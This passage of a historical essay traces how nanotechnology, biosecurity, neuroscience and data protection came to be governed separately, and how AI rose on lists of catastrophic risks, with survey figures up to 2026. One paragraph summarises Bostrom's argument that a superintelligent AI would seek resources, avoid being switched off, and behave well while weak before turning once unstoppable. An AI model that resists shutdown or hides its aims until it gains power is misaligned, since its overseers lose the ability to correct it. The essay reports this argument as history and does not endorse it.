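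Each of them would have accepted some reasons for studying a distant risk. Nordmann's model was climate change, where people had first checked that the trend was real and had not needed to assume any new capability. He would also examine a far-fetched vision if it was already guiding funded research, and he accepted thought experiments that were not presented as forecasts. Roache wanted the stakes to be high enough to outweigh a low probability. Grunwald wanted the assumptions behind an imagined future to have held up under scrutiny. All three could therefore agree to study climate change. They would have disagreed about a risk that the laws of nature permit but no existing research leads to, which is how many chemists saw grey goo.

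The problem also arises with technologies closer to the present. *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* (2014) reviews the debate on healthy people who take stimulants to think better. People were already using the drugs, but ethicists still relied on assumptions about how well they worked, how safe they were and how many people took them. The paper recommends stating such assumptions openly and checking them against research in other disciplines, which is close to what Grunwald wanted.

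### The same arguments again

The first issue of *NanoEthics* also contained a study by Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip. They thought there might be no ethics specific to nanotechnology, but that there was an ethics of new and emerging technologies, by which they meant a set of arguments that people repeat for each new technology in much the same order.

Promoters begin by calling the technology revolutionary, because they need money and allies. Critics accept that it is new and conclude that nobody knows what it will do. Promoters then play down the novelty, saying that soot has always contained nanoparticles and that education already enhances people. Critics can respond by asking whether the older practice was acceptable in the first place. If carbon nanotubes are worrying, perhaps exhaust fumes should be too. When neither side wins on consequences, they turn to rights, fairness and what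 makes a good life. Promoters tend to treat the question of the good life as a private matter, which takes it out of the public debate.

People can also respond to what they expect an opponent to say rather than what the opponent said. In 2003 Greenpeace UK published a fairly balanced report on nanotechnology, AI and robotics that discussed opportunities as well as risks. Two American advocates of nanotechnology called it misleading propaganda and a form of "industrial terrorism".

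Swierstra and Rip supported the pattern with well-chosen examples but did not count how often it occurred, so it is hard to say how regular it is. It does seem to have some predictive value, because Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, found several of the same features in the new debate on quantum technologies, including claims of radical novelty and calls for a separate ethics. However, they were looking for continuities, and they acknowledge the danger of overlooking what is new, which they call the "nothing-new trap".

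The recurrence of these arguments is better evidence of a common rhetoric than of a common ethics. "We have always done this" is a good argument only if the old and new exposures are similar, which toxicologists alone can establish. Knowing that people said the same about another technology doesn't help. Swierstra and Rip themselves thought nobody could make a stable assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology as a whole, because each new material might behave in unexpected ways. Their work therefore supports teaching ethicists and officials to recognise these arguments early, so that they can get to the facts of a particular case sooner. It doesn't support a single verdict or rulebook for the whole group of technologies.

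### Who would own the bits, atoms, neurons and genes

Much of this debate also left out power. Shelley-Egan had taken part in DEEPEN, an EU-funded nanotechnology ethics project that ran from 2006 to 2009. The project criticised what it called the "conversational mode" of responsible development, in which everybody could voice a concern because no decision would follow that left some people worse off and others better off.

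The ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation based in Canada, had started from that question. Its initials stand for erosion, technology and the concentration of corporate power. In 2003 it renamed the four converging fields BANG, after their basic units of bits, atoms, neurons and genes. The units were nearly the same as Roco and Bainbridge's, but the group expected companies that could manipulate all four to gain control over the raw materials of industry and life. It had campaigned for years against patents on seeds and genes, and feared that patents on nanoscale materials would extend such control to matter itself. It also worried that new materials might replace poor countries' exports, such as rubber or cotton.

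This makes ownership another reason for grouping technologies, alongside harm, science and administration. Evidence for it would be companies that held strong positions in several of the fields at once and had similar effects on the people who depended on them. The group had a good case about seeds, where a few companies had bought up much of the market. Its case for the whole set was weaker, because seed companies, chip makers and drug companies remained mostly separate businesses, and universities held many of the important nanotechnology patents.

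The ETC Group also wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Companies were already making them, so Nordmann could not have called this demand speculative. Promoters at first disputed the group's right to raise the matter, but within about two years the toxicity of nanoparticles had become a respectable research topic. Laboratories could study toxicity without threatening anyone's control over the technology, but the question of who would own it did not gain the same acceptance.

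### Speculation about AI

AI was one of Nordmann's examples. In 2006 Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption", so people should consider that it might exist by then. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take something incredible seriously, and compared the reasoning to arguments for creationism. This was rather unfair, since Bostrom had claimed only that nobody should rule out human-level AI, not that it was likely.

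Later events have supported Bostrom's position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar observes that as late as mid-2022 many people still thought real command of language would require human-level AI. General-purpose models then acquired that command, and Lazar sees no firm upper limit on what present methods can achieve. But the same literature took indefinite lifespans and molecular manufacturing just as seriously, and neither has arrived, so the progress in AI doesn't vindicate speculation in general. An ethicist in 2007 could not easily have told which of these futures would come true, and that is a reason to put a little work into several of them.

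Nordmann was willing to examine visions that guided funded research. AI would have met that test by 2010, when the founders of DeepMind started a company in London with general AI as its declared aim. From then on, ethicists could question the programme without predicting whether it would succeed.

Lazar discusses the nanotechnology debate and argues that looking ahead is especially worthwhile when progress is fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. He thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he concedes that the second is contentious. He contrasts AI with nanotechnology on the fourth, saying that ethicists could do little to shape the nanotechnology product itself. This slightly overstates the difference, since Erik Fisher's conversations in a nanotube laboratory did change how researchers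 worked, but a company can certainly revise a model's behaviour more easily than a chemist can revise a finished material.

Lazar would keep such work within a "technological horizon", meaning futures that people can understand from present systems and institutions. AI agents that carry out long tasks fall inside it. AI that transforms every part of society does so only if it will resemble today's systems and arrive in a world much like today's. Lazar expects that it will, but admits that reasonable experts disagree. As evidence that looking ahead works, he says that researchers warned early about discriminatory algorithms and that the harm so far has been smaller than their warnings might have led people to fear. That may be because developers listened or because the warnings were exaggerated, and he offers no comparison that would show which.

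The complaint about distraction has returned. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper replies, much as Roache did, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms. This is good evidence about how the public responds to headlines, but Nordmann was worried about how ethicists spend their time and funders their money, which the experiments did not measure.

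His objection to treating the future as settled has held up best. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises industry leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying the company was confident it knew how to build human-level AI. Lazar, who defends looking ahead, finds the same habit in much of the theory of AI extinction risk, where some writers predict the outcome without considering the society the system would operate in. Better models make the "if" more credible, but companies still have to decide to build the next system, and governments can still stop them.

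## How the grouping came apart, 2004–2016

While ethicists argued about how far ahead to look, governments had begun to deal with the grouped fields one at a time. Britain started with nanotechnology. In June 2003 its government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study. Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group, whose members included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and the head of the National Consumer Council. The two academies published the group's report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004.

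### Nanotechnology and chemical safety

Dowling's group thought the activities called nanotechnology had only their small scale in common, so it wrote of "nanotechnologies" in the plural. It spent little time on grey goo. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and noted that none of the industrialists it met had raised the subject.

Almost all the concerns the group took seriously were about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are loose rather than fixed inside a material. If a powder's particles are a tenth as wide, each gram has ten times as much surface, which is where reactions happen. A substance that is harmless as a coarse powder can therefore be toxic as a fine one, and tests on the coarse powder will not reveal this. Neither British law nor REACH, the European chemicals regulation then under negotiation, took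 account of the difference. A company could start making an existing substance as nanoparticles without any additional tests.

The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances. They wanted a safety committee to approve nanoparticles before companies used them in cosmetics, and they wanted ingredient lists to mention them. They said that factories and laboratories should handle nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that nobody should use loose nanoparticles to clean up groundwater until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The academies also asked for a toxicity research centre, funded at £5–6 million a year for ten years. With these measures in place, they saw no case for the moratorium that the ETC Group had demanded.

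Few researchers had studied what happens when people inhale manufactured nanoparticles, so the working group relied on analogies with exhaust fumes and mineral dust. It warned that carbon nanotubes might behave like asbestos. In 2008 a team that included one of its members, the physician Anthony Seaton, injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and lesions like those from asbestos, but short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one rigid type as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify the rest, so even carbon nanotubes could not be judged safe or unsafe as a group.

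Before officials could regulate nanomaterials, they had to define them. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended that a material should count as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Because the threshold is based on number rather than weight, a powder with equal numbers of particles 10 and 1,000 nanometres wide would qualify, although the small ones make up only about a millionth of its weight. The definition has the weakness that Schummer saw in nanotechnology as a field, since a regulator cannot judge from size alone whether a particle is toxic.

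Legislation followed slowly, after voluntary reporting schemes in Britain and the United States had attracted few companies. A 2009 European law required cosmetics labels to identify nanomaterials, starting in 2013. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, came into force in 2007 with no specific provisions on nanomaterials, and companies did not have to supply separate safety data on nanoscale forms until January 2020. Even then, the EU did not adopt the British academies' proposal, made more than fifteen years earlier, to treat these forms as new substances. The people who worked out the details were mostly toxicologists and chemical regulators, who had long experience with asbestos and industrial dust.

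### Biosecurity and synthetic biology

The biotechnology safety rules that followed Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents. In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Two years later a National Research Council committee described seven kinds of experiment that could help a bioterrorist, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a germ easier to spread. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on such research.

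Synthetic biology also drew in bioethicists. In May 2010 Craig Venter's research institute announced a bacterium whose genome its scientists had assembled from chemically made DNA. President Obama asked his bioethics commission, chaired by the political scientist Amy Gutmann, to study the implications within six months. In *New Directions*, published that December, the commission made 18 recommendations. It saw no need for a moratorium or a new agency and favoured "prudent vigilance", meaning that officials should keep reassessing the risks as the science developed. The ETC Group and more than fifty other organisations objected that this left the industry to regulate itself.

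A harder case came the following year, with H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The NIH had funded both projects. In December 2011 the biosecurity board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

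This was about as close as a government came to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge. The board reversed its position after little more than three months. At the end of March, its members backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. They had seen revised manuscripts and heard arguments that the findings would help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to share the missing details only with the officials and scientists who needed them.

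The research rules that followed were narrow. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review research that involved any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review procedure. As with the NIH guidelines of 1976, the government relied mainly on its control of funding, so the rules mostly did not cover laboratories with only private funding.

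### Neuroethics and the brain programmes

Ethicists interested in the brain had organised separately from the start. In May 2002, five months after the American convergence workshop, neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers held a conference in San Francisco called "Neuroethics: Mapping the Field". The field had its own society by 2006 and its own journal by 2008.

Brain research gained large budgets in 2013. In January the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project, a ten-year plan to simulate the human brain on computers at a cost of about €1 billion. In April Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a plan to develop tools for recording the activity of large numbers of neurons, with about $100 million in initial funding. Both programmes funded work on ethics, as big research programmes normally did by then.

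Obama also asked Gutmann's commission to consider the ethics of neuroscience. Its second volume on the subject, published in March 2015, covered changing the brain's abilities, research on people who may be unable to consent, and the use of neuroscience in court. Enhancement, which had dominated the debate on convergence, was now only part of the first of these topics. The commission's first recommendation was to prioritize existing ways of keeping brains healthy, such as exercise, sleep and the removal of lead paint.

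The Human Brain Project resembled NBIC research because it joined neuroscience to computing, but the fields did not combine smoothly. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott, partly because the project's leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core. Many signatories doubted that anyone knew enough about the brain to simulate it.

### Privacy and cybersecurity

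Information technology already had its own laws, including a US computer crime law passed in 1986 and an EU data protection directive adopted in 1995. The problems grew in scale in the 2010s. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting. In February 2014 the US standards institute published a voluntary cybersecurity framework for power companies, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and a directive on network security three months later.

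The British academies had warned in 2004 that tiny networked sensors could be used for covert surveillance, and Nordmann's group had a similar worry. They were right about the surveillance, but the sensors turned out to be in phones that people bought and carried voluntarily. Data protection law handled this reasonably well because it applies to personal data however a company collects it. A regulator investigating a phone app therefore did not have to decide whether any part of the phone was nanotechnology.

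### What became of convergence

Advocates of convergence responded by broadening the concept. In *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Converging Technologies*, Roco, Rejeski and colleagues (2013) replaced NBIC with "Converging Knowledge, Technologies, and Society". They argued that opportunities for innovation grow at least in proportion to M × N, where M is the number of contributing disciplines and N is the number of application areas. But M × N only counts possible pairings of disciplines and areas, which is not evidence that any pairing will lead to a product. The formula also applies to any set of disciplines, including geology and law as well as nanotechnology and neuroscience.

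Roco and colleagues wanted governance to be transformative, responsible, inclusive and visionary across the converging fields. But their examples of actual regulation are mostly separate American groups for information technology, the genome, bioethics and nanotechnology. The main exception is a White House committee on emerging technologies, set up in 2010, which coordinated policy across agencies.

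The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was more sceptical of the label. In October 2013 its science policy committee approved the paper later published as *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014), which distinguishes "converging technologies", the umbrella term, from "technology convergence", the actual combining of particular fields. People had been using the two phrases interchangeably. The OECD described NBIC as a "visioning exercise" that had not started from an observed trend, and cited the CONTECS study on NBIC's role in raising money for nanotechnology. It warned that too much emphasis on the label might hinder the research. The label had also had little influence in Asia, South America and the Middle East, though Israel had budgeted at least $120 million for a programme on converging technologies from 2007 to 2012.

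The OECD cited synthetic biology and a Japanese programme that combined electronics with photonics, the technology of light, to design better chips as good examples of convergence. It also observed that people had made similar claims about materials science in the 1950s and biotechnology in the 1980s. If so, convergence is a fairly ordinary way for new fields to form, and there is little reason to expect it to produce one distinctive kind of danger.

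American funders now use "convergence" mainly for a way of organising research. The NSF made it one of its ten "Big Ideas" in 2016. *Growing Convergence Research*, the NSF's call for a programme still active in 2026, defines it in two parts: a "specific and compelling problem" and deep integration across disciplines. This is close to the European definition of 2004, in which the goal determined the list of fields. The projects that the NSF presented in its 2026 lectures included sensors for phosphorus, materials made with DNA, and farms that also produce renewable energy. A larger programme, the Convergence Accelerator, offered teams up to $750,000 for the first year and up to $5 million for three more years. The NSF archived the Accelerator's call in June 2025.

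NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) has agency-wide headings for AI, quantum information science, advanced materials and manufacturing, and "biotechnology, including neuroscience", but none for nanotechnology or convergence.

### Why molecular manufacturing lost attention

Nobody took over molecular manufacturing. Toxicologists had nothing to test, and the National Research Council's 2006 review had left its feasibility open. The most careful later assessment by a funder is probably Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief review by the American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Nick Beckstead prepared it after conversations with Drexler, Chris Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and the nanotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone. (Beckstead had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford, and disclosed this.)

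Beckstead found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible. The British academies had been dismissive of Drexler's ideas, but the two pages discussing them cited only his exchange with Smalley, one paper he had written with Phoenix, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Most of the people Beckstead interviewed thought some version of the technology was possible in principle, but they disagreed about how to develop it. Drexler favoured starting with large biological molecules in water and using them to build harder machines, while Jones accepted the first step but saw no clear route to the second.

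Drexler and Phoenix considered rapid weapons production the most serious danger. Drexler had calculated that a mature manufacturing system could double its own productive capacity in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, a kilogram of machinery could grow to about 400 kilograms in a day and 160 tonnes in two. A country with such factories might mass-produce drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium, before its rivals could respond. A small group might also use the factories to make weapons cheaply. Drexler and Phoenix expected these dangers to arrive well before grey goo.

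Open Philanthropy nevertheless judged that policy research might achieve little until there was more agreement about whether the technology was feasible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if governments invested heavily and agreed on a path, but the other three interviewees expected it to take longer. The interviewees also thought that a careful observer would be very unlikely to be surprised unless a government developed the technology in secret. This is a good reason to delay policy research, provided that somebody monitors the technology's progress.

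Few people were working on molecular manufacturing. The National Nanotechnology Initiative had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, but there was no focused effort to develop it. In 2013, the Foresight Institute had an income of about $814,000, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. Drexler blamed the lack of progress on confusion about feasibility, which discouraged funding. Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard, though he estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Both may have been right, since researchers without funding can't produce the demonstrations that would attract it.

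Many social scientists working on responsible innovation had taken the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against working on distant technologies. By 2015 organisations concerned about AI had proposed technical research agendas for reducing its risks, but Drexler knew of no equivalent for molecular manufacturing.

The position has changed little since. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates the problem as potentially significant but less urgent because so few people are investing in the technology. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field still at an early stage, with a literature dominated by old, speculative papers.

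### The nanotechnology programme in 2026

The NNI still reports to Congress under the 2003 law. President Biden's administration requested a record $2.2 billion for it for 2025. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) gives President Trump's request for 2026 as $1.45 billion, 36% less than the $2.25 billion that agencies spent in 2024. Because this is a request, it is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of the programme's size.

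The administration requested $15.5 million for responsible development, which includes research on safety and social effects, down from $53.9 million in 2024. This was a much steeper cut than the one it proposed for the total budget. The federal institute for worker safety, which spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, would get no nanotechnology funding, although people are most likely to breathe in loose nanoparticles at work. The military's share would grow.

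The National Science and Technology Council defends the programme mostly by pointing to other fields, including quantum computing, biotechnology and especially AI, which needs more efficient chips. Congress had mentioned AI as a concern in the 2003 nanotechnology law, but officials now cite it as a reason to fund nanotechnology. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) considered whether the programme should continue and recommended that Congress renew it as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", with an emphasis on laboratories and instruments that researchers in many fields could share.

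### Whether the idea failed

The grouping failed as an account of danger. By 2004, self-replication, the danger Joy thought the technologies shared, was a serious concern only in biology. The remaining hazards had little in common, as the rules for them show. European chemical regulators ask how large a particle is, American biosecurity reviewers ask which germ and what kind of experiment are involved, and data protection lawyers ask whether information identifies a person. None of these tests is much use in the other two fields.

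The growth of specialist communities explains who took over each field better than it explains why the grouping broke up. Toxicologists, biosafety officers and data protection lawyers were working long before 2000, so most of the fields went back to people who had already dealt with similar problems. If the fields had shared a danger, these specialists would have needed each other constantly, but they needed each other only sometimes. Ordering DNA, for example, involves both computing and biology, because a customer can send a company a sequence as a computer file and receive the physical molecule by post. In October 2010 the US government issued guidance asking such companies to check their customers and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous germs. But biosecurity specialists could write that guidance without a general theory of converging technologies.

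The idea was more accurate as a description of research, because some fields were combining in twos and threes, and the NSF still funds such work. But funders don't need a fixed list of four technologies to support it.

Dividing the work among specialists left out any risk that had no specialists. Molecular manufacturing was left out because regulators had nothing yet to examine. Superhuman AI was in the same position in 2004, when no agency had an obvious reason to take responsibility for it.

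## AI on the lists of catastrophic risks, 2002–2026

A few philosophers, programmers and futurists were already worried about superhuman AI, and they kept working on it after governments lost interest in the grouping. One of them, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose remark about human-level AI Nordmann attacked, presented a paper on threats to humanity's survival at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He published it the next year as *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He thanked Bill Joy, John Leslie and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, among others.

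Unlike Joy, Bostrom grouped risks by how bad the worst outcome could be, whatever the cause. His list could include an asteroid, an engineered virus and a badly designed AI, which need not share a science, a mechanism or a remedy. If one risk turned out to be harmless, the others could stay on the list, and each could be ranked as more or less serious without reassessing the rest.

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off third. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, an engineered germ fifth, and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

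Bostrom devoted only one paragraph to AI as a cause of extinction. He wrote that programmers might mistakenly give a superintelligence a goal that leads it to destroy humanity, and that its intellectual advantage might give it the power to do so. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, "in the process killing the person who asked the question". The disaster happens because the machine pursues the wrong goal it was given, not because someone steals it or uses it as a weapon. Bostrom also described futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it could have had, for instance because a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on everyone else.

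He agreed with Joy that destructive nanobots would probably be easier to build than a defence against them. But like Kurzweil and More, he rejected relinquishment, because no ban would be completely effective and a single breach could be fatal. He instead proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanobots were ready, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually.

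This argument for hurrying depends heavily on nanotechnology being close. If molecular manufacturing is decades away, the risk of giving a superintelligence the wrong goal is just as large, but there is much less reason to want one early. The threat of engineered germs would still be one reason.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it. He also complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks.

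### Two institutes and a book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first they wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that an AI with the wrong goals would be a disaster, and the institute turned to making AI "friendly". In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was set up with money from the technology author James Martin. Global catastrophic risk was one of its four research programmes.

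*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Cirkovic, brought the two groups together. The editors asked whether their subject was any more coherent than "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium", and gave three reasons why it was. First, some of the risks share causal steps, since asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all cool the climate by filling the air with soot and dust. Second, many of them raise the same problems of method, such as how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Third, people with limited money and attention have to compare risks to choose between them. The first reason is a good one, but it does not apply to AI, whose inclusion in the book rested on the other two.

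Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, which the editors placed with climate change and pandemics under unintended consequences. He described a superintelligence as a very powerful optimisation process, a system that can find the rare actions that bring about a particular result. He treated when machines might reach human-level intelligence and how fast they would then improve as separate questions, so a long wait could still end in a very sudden change. Designers could fail philosophically, by choosing a goal that sounds good but is misguided or worthless, or technically, by choosing a good goal but building a system that pursues something else. He concluded that researchers must learn how to make a superintelligence friendly before anyone learns how to build one.

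Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder's chapter on nanotechnology appeared under hostile acts, alongside nuclear war and bioterrorism. They thought that the nanoscale technologies of 2008 posed no new global catastrophic risk, but that molecular manufacturing might, because it could let individuals, companies or countries obtain weapons capable of killing every unprotected person. They wanted as few people as possible to have such weapons until adequate defences existed.

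By 2008, the two dangers that Joy had treated as one appeared in different parts of the same book, with different remedies. Phoenix and Treder's remedy required governments to control who had a technology, while Yudkowsky's required a theory, which a small private institute could start working on without anyone's permission.

The editors called AI arguably the main long-term challenge to humanity, but wrote that it was not imminent and was a more controversial worry than pandemics.

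### The Oxford survey of 2008

At a conference on global catastrophic risks held by the Oxford institute on 17–20 July 2008, participants filled in an informal questionnaire asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers. Molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied as the most likely causes of human extinction, at 5% each. The median was 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident. For extinction from any cause, it was 19%.

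The order was very different for smaller disasters. For at least a million deaths, nanotechnology weapons had a median of 25% and AI only 10%, which put AI seventh out of eight, behind nuclear terrorism. But the median for AI fell only to 5% for a billion deaths and stayed at 5% for extinction, while the median for an engineered pandemic fell from 30% for a million deaths to 10% and then 2%. The respondents seem to have thought, much as the book's editors did, that superintelligence would leave people either safe or doomed. They didn't think an AI disaster was especially likely, but they put AI at the top for extinction because they thought such a disaster would probably kill everyone.

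Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and excluding those would have raised the medians. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more probability when it is listed separately, and the availability heuristic, judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. Selection was also a problem, since people who think global catastrophe very unlikely don't usually attend a four-day conference about it.

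Some respondents would have avoided funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have these technologies first.

### New organisations and new money

The Oxford institute soon surveyed experts about AI alone. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, one drawn from the most-cited AI researchers. The respondents expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

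The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge kept a broader range of interests. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded it in 2012. Rees had written the foreword to the 2008 book, where he suggested keeping one's mind "open, or at least ajar" to superintelligent machines. In 2015 CSER welcomed a World Economic Forum report that discussed AI, synthetic biology and gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population). CSER listed these three, but not nanotechnology, as being of particular interest to it.

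Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to a much larger audience. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that nearly every goal would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. He thought it might also behave well while it was weak and change once nobody could stop it. In 2002 he had treated nanotechnology as a separate danger and a worse one than AI, but in the book it appears partly as a tool that such a machine might use to take over.

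In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. Academic and industrial AI researchers attended, along with people who had worried about superintelligence for years. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects. Most of the projects were in university departments, on subjects such as how to verify software or teach a program what people value. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for an AI policy centre under Bostrom.

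In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI risk, and advised donors not to support it. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind, and he made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within twenty years, that few other donors were funding work on the risks, and that there was now useful work to fund. Molecular manufacturing was just as neglected, but Open Philanthropy's 2015 review had found little for policy researchers to do. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the AI company OpenAI $30 million, more than four times the total for the Puerto Rico round.

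### Later estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. He warned that the numbers were meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful exercise, in which 169 people exchanged forecasts and arguments from June to October 2022. Roughly half were experts on particular risks, and the others were "superforecasters" with good records on short-range questions. Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*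 gives the overall medians, and Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives those for AI.

The newest comparable survey is from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the risk by 2100 under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

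| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Molecular nanotechnology | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | No separate figure | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | No separate figure | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | No separate figure | 6% |
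| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | No separate figure | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | No separate figure | 20% |
| Experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No separate figure | 15% if progress is rapid |

The median estimates for separate risks don't necessarily add up to the median estimate for the total. Suppose three people estimate two risks. The first gives 10% to AI and 1% to nanotechnology, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives 1% to each. Both medians are 1%, so they add up to 2%. But the three people's totals are 11%, 11% and 2%, so the median total is 11%. The 2008 questions also overlapped, since a war fought with nanotechnology weapons would count under two headings. To avoid adding medians, the Forecasting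 Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent and then took the median of those shares. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The table can't show a trend either, because each row comes from different people, and estimates can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a nearly identical question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the audience's was around 50% before the event began. In the last two rows of the table, the experts of 2022 were a few dozen AI specialists in a tournament on existential risk, while *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the later panel's experts as computer scientists,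 economists and technologists. The fall from 12% to 10% or 2% therefore doesn't mean that experts became less worried.

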